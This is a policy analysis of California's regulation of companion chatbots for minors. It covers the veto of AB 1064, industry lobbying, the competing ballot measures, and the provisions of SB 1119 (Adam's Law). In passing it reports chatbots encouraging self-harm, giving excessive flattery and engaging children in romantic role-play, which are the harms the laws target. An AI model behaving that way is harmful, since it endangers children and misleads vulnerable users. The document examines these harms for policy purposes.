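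Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, its most since it began lobbying there in 2010, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). Google spent more than $3.5 million, Anthropic more than $200,000 and OpenAI more than $155,000. These totals also cover the companies' lobbying on state matters other than AB 1064. In July 2025, Meta also put $20 million into a new political committee to support candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation.

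### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, reprinted in *Governor's Veto*, Newsom accepted that the danger was real but objected to the bill's remedy. He began by referring to "a handful of disturbing instances" of chatbots behaving inappropriately or dangerously, and later called the interactions the bill addressed "abhorrent".

Newsom wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI tools. He was predicting how companies would respond, but he did not say which provision would cause this. It could have been the "not foreseeably capable" test, the definition or the penalties. By the end of the message he no longer hedged, and promised an approach that did not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether".

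The prediction was reasonable for companion chatbots but much less so for conversational AI in general, because operators could have switched off a companion feature for teenagers. The message first used the bill's term, "companion chatbot", and then switched to "conversational AI tools" without mentioning the difference.

Newsom's second argument was that adolescents must learn to use AI safely because it is already shaping the world they will live in. He wanted them to understand how AI works and spot bias and misinformation in its output. This is a good reason to let a 16-year-old use a chatbot in class, but hardly a reason to let them have one that remembers their troubles and acts as a romantic partner. The argument counts against AB 1064 only if the bill would also have kept minors from using ordinary AI tools.

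Newsom's argument was about adolescents and might have supported a rule that varied with age, but he did not ask for one. AB 1064 treated a 17-year-old the same as a seven-year-old. Megan Stokes, CCIA's state policy director, had complained to the Daily Journal that other states' technology laws often distinguish teenagers from younger children.

Before making either of these arguments, Newsom presented SB 243, which he had signed hours before the veto, as his answer to the problem. He overstated the law, writing that it required operators to "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for minors, when it requires only reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (2025) more accurately referred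 to explicit images.

SB 243 also does not specifically address sycophancy or the encouragement of drug use, violence or disordered eating. Another new law, AB 489, bars chatbots from posing as health care professionals, which covers part of what AB 1064 would have done about therapy. SB 243 did not give Newsom a reason to reject AB 1064, since the two could have operated together, as both authors had said. His case for the veto therefore depended on the predicted ban.

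Finally, Newsom promised to work with legislators on a bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243 and let young people use AI in a safe and age-appropriate way. CCIA, an industry group, had asked for something similar in its letter of 19 September, which requested a veto that would allow "an opportunity to refine it in the next session". Newsom left out most of the letter's other arguments, including those about free speech, families' right to sue and lost tax revenue.

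### The reactions, and whether lobbying caused the veto

Bauer-Kahan said she was "sorely disappointed to see Governor Newsom side with Big Tech" over bereaved families (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*). She told Axios she was open to talks with his administration about a bill that struck the right balance. James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder and chief executive, said Newsom had been "under tremendous pressure" from the industry. He called SB 243 "basically a Nothing Burger" and promised to bring a stronger bill in 2026.

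Padilla's office celebrated SB 243 by quoting his September floor speech, in which he called the bill's safeguards "the bedrock for further regulation". OpenAI also praised the new law. TechNet thanked Newsom for his "thoughtful consideration" of AB 1064 and said that the bill had threatened students' learning tools and "potentially life-saving medical treatments". A medical treatment seems unlikely to have met the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

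Steyer's account has some support. Trade groups had been making Newsom's central objection for months in letters, op-eds and advertisements. His office had worked on SB 243 while its author was making concessions the industry wanted. Technology companies had also threatened to leave California over AI regulation. Activists told Wong (2025, *State Yields on AI Laws*) that the threat appeared to have worked.

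Meta also gave $1,245,000 to nonprofits in 2025, through 34 donations requested by California officials, including Newsom. State law allows these "behested payments" and requires officials to disclose them. Newsom's spokesman, Izzy Gardon, told CalMatters that the payments "do not influence the governor or any state decision-making". CalMatters did not report how much of the money Newsom had requested, or any link between a payment and AB 1064.

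Some of Newsom's other decisions that autumn went against industry groups. He signed SB 53, which regulates developers of the largest AI models, and AB 56, Bauer-Kahan's bill for health warnings on social media, both of which CCIA had criticised. He also signed SB 243 against the wishes of TechNet and the American Innovators Network. On the day of the veto, Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) celebrated his approval of AB 56 and AB 1043. The industry may have put its greatest effort into AB 1064, but its money and access clearly did not decide every bill.

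Public evidence shows that the trade groups made the argument Newsom adopted, but not that he would have signed AB 1064 without their campaign. The bill's wording gave him a substantial reason to hesitate, and he could have reached the same view by reading it. Legislators had more to fear from Meta's new political committee than Newsom did, because many of them faced elections in 2026 and he could not run for governor again, but they still passed the bill by large majorities.

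Those majorities exceeded the two thirds of each house needed to override a veto. But the Assembly struck AB 1064 from its file on 22 January 2026, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, and its supporters had to start again with a new bill.

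## From the veto to Adam's Law, October 2025 to December 2026

About a week after the veto, Common Sense Media filed a ballot measure that would have put much of AB 1064's language to voters in November 2026. Californians can pass ordinary state laws this way, without the Legislature or the governor. The campaign needed 546,651 valid signatures.

### The ballot measures

The California Kids AI Safety Act went further than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It revived the risk tiers, product registration, labels and audits that Bauer-Kahan had dropped in May 2025 to save money, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. A child harmed by a violation could have claimed $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million, or three times the actual damages if that was more. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2025) estimated that regulation and enforcement might cost the state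 tens of millions of dollars a year, and noted that some companies might respond by restricting use by minors.

OpenAI responded with its own measure, filed by the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk on 5 December. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) repeated SB 243 almost word for word, so it would have given users almost nothing new. Its closing clauses mattered more. If voters had approved both measures, only the one with more votes would have taken effect. The Legislature could then have amended OpenAI's measure only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. CalMatters reported that critics called the filing manipulative, and those clauses give the charge some support.

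On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their rival ballot measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 months earlier. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, said Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. James Steyer still hoped the Legislature would act first, which he said "would save us a lot of money" (Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026)).

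The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* kept many of AB 1064's concerns but dropped its central rule, which would have kept chatbots from children based on what the chatbots were capable of doing. It also dropped the items on therapy and on validating a child's beliefs. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages, take reasonable steps against content that encouraged disordered eating or exposed children to explicit sex, and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm. Penalties fell from $25,000 per violation to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct, and only the Attorney General could enforce the new duties.

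The measure also defined "severe harm", which companies had to assess and guard against, as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. That definition would not have covered a child left depressed but physically unhurt by months of sexualised conversation. The clause on emotional dependence covered only statements that would lead a child to think the chatbot was human, so, read literally, a chatbot that admitted to being software could have encouraged a child to rely on it.

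Some of Common Sense Media's 2025 allies objected. Tech Oversight California and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a group that had sponsored AI laws, circulated a critical letter in February. Common Cause (2026) published a copy addressed to four committee chairs, including Bauer-Kahan. The groups complained that the definition of harm ignored mental and emotional distress. CITED's director, John Bennett, also objected that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

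The letter overstated one point when it said the measure would exempt AI companies from California's existing laws. A child could still have sued individually for actual harm under other state laws, though the measure did not protect class actions in the same way. The critics had a stronger case about future changes, which would have needed a two-thirds vote in each house. Padilla shared that concern, although he mistakenly thought the measure would amend the state constitution rather than an ordinary statute.

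The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Two days later, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to proceed (Fairplay, 2026). But the campaign committee stayed open, and in March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure entirely. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote in a letter quoted by EPIC (2026).

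### SB 1119 and AB 2023

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February, five days after that statement. Wicks and Bauer-Kahan carried a parallel bill, AB 2023, in the Assembly. Neither bill had an outside sponsor, but both built on the framework of the abandoned ballot measure, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). They kept the measure's age assurance, risk assessments, parental controls and audits. They also let families sue and covered severe psychological harm, which addressed two of the critics' main complaints.

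In April, SB 1119 passed two Senate committees 7 to 0 and 13 to 0, and AB 2023 passed the Assembly privacy committee 13 to 2 (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026)). Kate Sanchez, a Republican who had voted against an early version of AB 1064, became a coauthor of SB 1119.

The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego argued in April that AB 2023 did too little, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). By July the institute was offering to support SB 1119 if legislators strengthened the bill. Encode and Children Now supported the bills but asked for stronger versions.

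A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended to remove duties the coalition considered prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network complained that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The final text at least partly met both objections. It deleted SB 243's separate rules for known minors and exempted operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from audits until 2032.

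The most important late changes concerned liability. Amendments on 17 August added a general duty to ensure that a chatbot did not pose an unreasonable risk of harm to a minor. Amendments on 28 August removed both that duty and families' right to punitive damages under the bill, according to a comparison of the versions published by CalMatters. A family suing under Adam's Law must therefore show that the operator broke one of the law's specific rules. Families can still seek punitive damages under other laws, which Adam's Law leaves intact.

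OpenAI endorsed the bill on 31 August, three days after those amendments. It said the measure "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The timing suggests that the reduced liability helped, but OpenAI had already backed much of the framework in January and might have supported the bill without that change.

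The Assembly passed SB 1119 by 64 votes to 4 that day, and the Senate accepted the changes by 39 to 0. Adam Raine's parents called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward" in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September.

The same day, he signed a social media law that requires companies either to remove "addictive" features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the law would amount to a full ban for under-16s. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a similar prediction, so by 2026 he evidently did not consider the risk of excluding minors decisive, at least for social media.

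### What Adam's Law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect that definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots.

Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For an app, they can rely largely on the age signal that AB 1043 requires from phones and app stores. When no signal establishes the user's age, as often happens in a web browser, they must use the "reasonably determined" standard from SB 976, which AB 1064 also used. The Attorney General's proposed rules for that standard allow facial age estimation and government identification, among other methods, but not a user's own statement of age.

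Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. The operator must also publish a child safety policy. It may not sell children's personal information or target advertising using what a child reveals about themselves in a chat, though it may show advertisements related to products the child showed interest in during that session.

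Some protections are settings that only a parent can change. By default, push notifications are off, sessions are limited to one hour, and total chat time is limited to two hours a day. Memory of earlier conversations is also off, although operators may provide it to 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to keep safety measures from weakening. A child without a linked parent account keeps the defaults. Parents can block access for a child under 16.

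The crisis rules require a referral to a suicide hotline or similar service. When an operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent with a linked account, connect the child directly with a crisis line, or do both. Lecher's report that operators must alert parents is therefore too broad at this stage. Once an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. Those records could help families in court, since chat logs have been central to the lawsuits.

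The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's release if that is later, and then every two years. The Attorney General receives a summary and can demand the full report only for cause. The audits restore the outside check that was removed from SB 243 in 2025, but the first deadline falls more than two years after this law was signed, and little detail will be public.

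Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most duties towards children start on 1 July. This appears to leave a six-month gap, because SB 243's special rules for known minors (telling them the chatbot is AI, reminding them to take breaks and limiting sexual content) end in January and their replacements start in July. SB 243's suicide protocol continues throughout.

### Adam's Law and AB 1064 compared

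| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Adam's Law (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those with all three companion features | Those capable of meeting a user's social needs |
| Age | From 2027, treat users as children unless reasonably determined otherwise | From 2027, determine age or protect everyone |
| Harmful replies | Chatbot must be "not foreseeably capable" of them | Operator must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
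| Memory, notifications, time limits | No rules | Protective defaults under parents' control |
| Crisis response | No protocol | Referral, plus a parent's notification or direct crisis access for imminent threats |
| Outside checks | None | Risk assessments before release; audits from 2029 |
| Civil penalties | $25,000 per violation | Per affected child: up to $5,000 for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one |
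| Families' lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages for harm from any violation | Actual damages for harm from breaches of five sets of duties |

Adam's Law lets families sue over violations of its rules on the crisis protocol, general safeguards, default settings, notices that the chatbot is AI, and forbidden outputs, but not over a missing risk assessment or the misuse of a child's data. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress.

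Most of AB 1064's forbidden behaviours returned. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating or harm to others, and from discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult. The therapy provision became a ban on diagnosing or treating a child, with an exception for regulated medical devices. The general provision on encouraging illegal activity did not return.

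AB 1064 covered any erotic or sexually explicit interaction, whereas Adam's Law covers obscene matter and sexual abuse material. This is narrower because obscenity is a stricter legal category, so some explicit text may fall outside it. But Adam's Law is broader in also covering expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child. That would include much of the role-play Megan Garcia described in her lawsuit, even where the words were not explicit.

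AB 1064's worst-drafted item, on putting validation ahead of accuracy, became a rule against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The new wording now allows a chatbot to tell a seven-year-old that Santa is real, but it misses part of the problem, because a chatbot can agree with a dangerous belief without praising anyone. In June, SB 1119 had covered excessive validation designed to increase engagement, which was closer to the behaviour that Cheng and colleagues measured.

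Several items on the list have no counterpart in AB 1064. They include claiming to be conscious, claiming a special understanding of the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and helping the child hide their chatbot use from parents.

The change in the legal test matters more than the longer list. In the earlier hypothetical, a chatbot gave ten forbidden answers in ten million conversations with 500,000 minors. Read literally, AB 1064 would have made it illegal for the operator to offer that chatbot at all. Under Adam's Law, the ten answers would not by themselves prove a violation. A court would ask what the operator knew, what it tested, and what it did to prevent such answers.

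This makes compliance possible, but it gives families more to prove. In a future case like the Raines', an operator could cite repeated crisis referrals as evidence of reasonable measures. Those referrals would have been no defence under the literal AB 1064 test. The family could reply that a chatbot that kept producing harmful answers after so many warnings needed stronger safeguards. The operator's risk assessment could help either side.

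For negligence, the operator would face a maximum penalty of $50,000 if only ten children counted as affected, or $2.5 billion if it had left push notifications on for all 500,000. The default-settings requirements have no reasonableness test, so prosecutors should find breaches of them much easier to prove than inadequate safeguards.

Adam's Law also closes the loophole that would have let operators avoid AB 1064 by turning off memory for minors. Memory is now off by default for most children, and the other duties still apply. An operator might argue that a chatbot without memory cannot sustain a relationship and so isn't a companion, but a court would probably reject a reading in which complying with the memory rule exempted the operator from all the others.

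### Companies that turn minors away

Character.ai banned under-18s after the veto, though no statute required it to, which shows that the threat of liability can be enough to make a company exclude minors. This supports the trade groups' prediction for businesses built around companionship, but it is much weaker evidence about general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have other things to offer teenagers. OpenAI, for example, backed rules for serving minors instead of excluding them.

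The state's fiscal analysts drew a similar distinction between the ballot measures. They thought Common Sense Media's original version, which included a capability test like AB 1064's, might lead companies to restrict use by under-18s. For the merged measure, the Legislative Analyst's Office mentioned only redesigned products, limits on certain features for children and higher compliance costs. The original also contained risk tiers and large damages, so the capability test may not explain the whole difference.

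Adam's Law still gives companies a reason to exclude minors. An operator that does so need only carry out age assurance and publicly describe its method. For a small start-up, that may be cheaper than building parental controls and a crisis protocol. But if such an operator mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, the duties on harmful replies appear not to apply, and the parents cannot sue under Adam's Law over the age check. They would have to rely on a public prosecutor or on other laws.

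### Courts, Congress and early compliance

No one appears to have challenged Adam's Law in court by early December 2026. A challenger could raise the free-speech objection that industry groups made to AB 1064, because the law still defines forbidden outputs by what a chatbot tells a child. The law may be easier to defend because it requires only reasonable measures, and it has a severability clause.

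Congress could also preempt the law by passing a federal statute that displaces conflicting state rules. According to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026), the industry's campaign for favourable federal legislation was failing by July 2026, and OpenAI was lobbying state by state.

Companies have until July 2027 to meet most of the requirements, so there is little compliance to judge yet. The age assurance requirement takes effect first. California's Attorney General is due to finalise the age rules by the end of 2026, only weeks before operators have to start using them. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires operators to estimate users' ages, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states.
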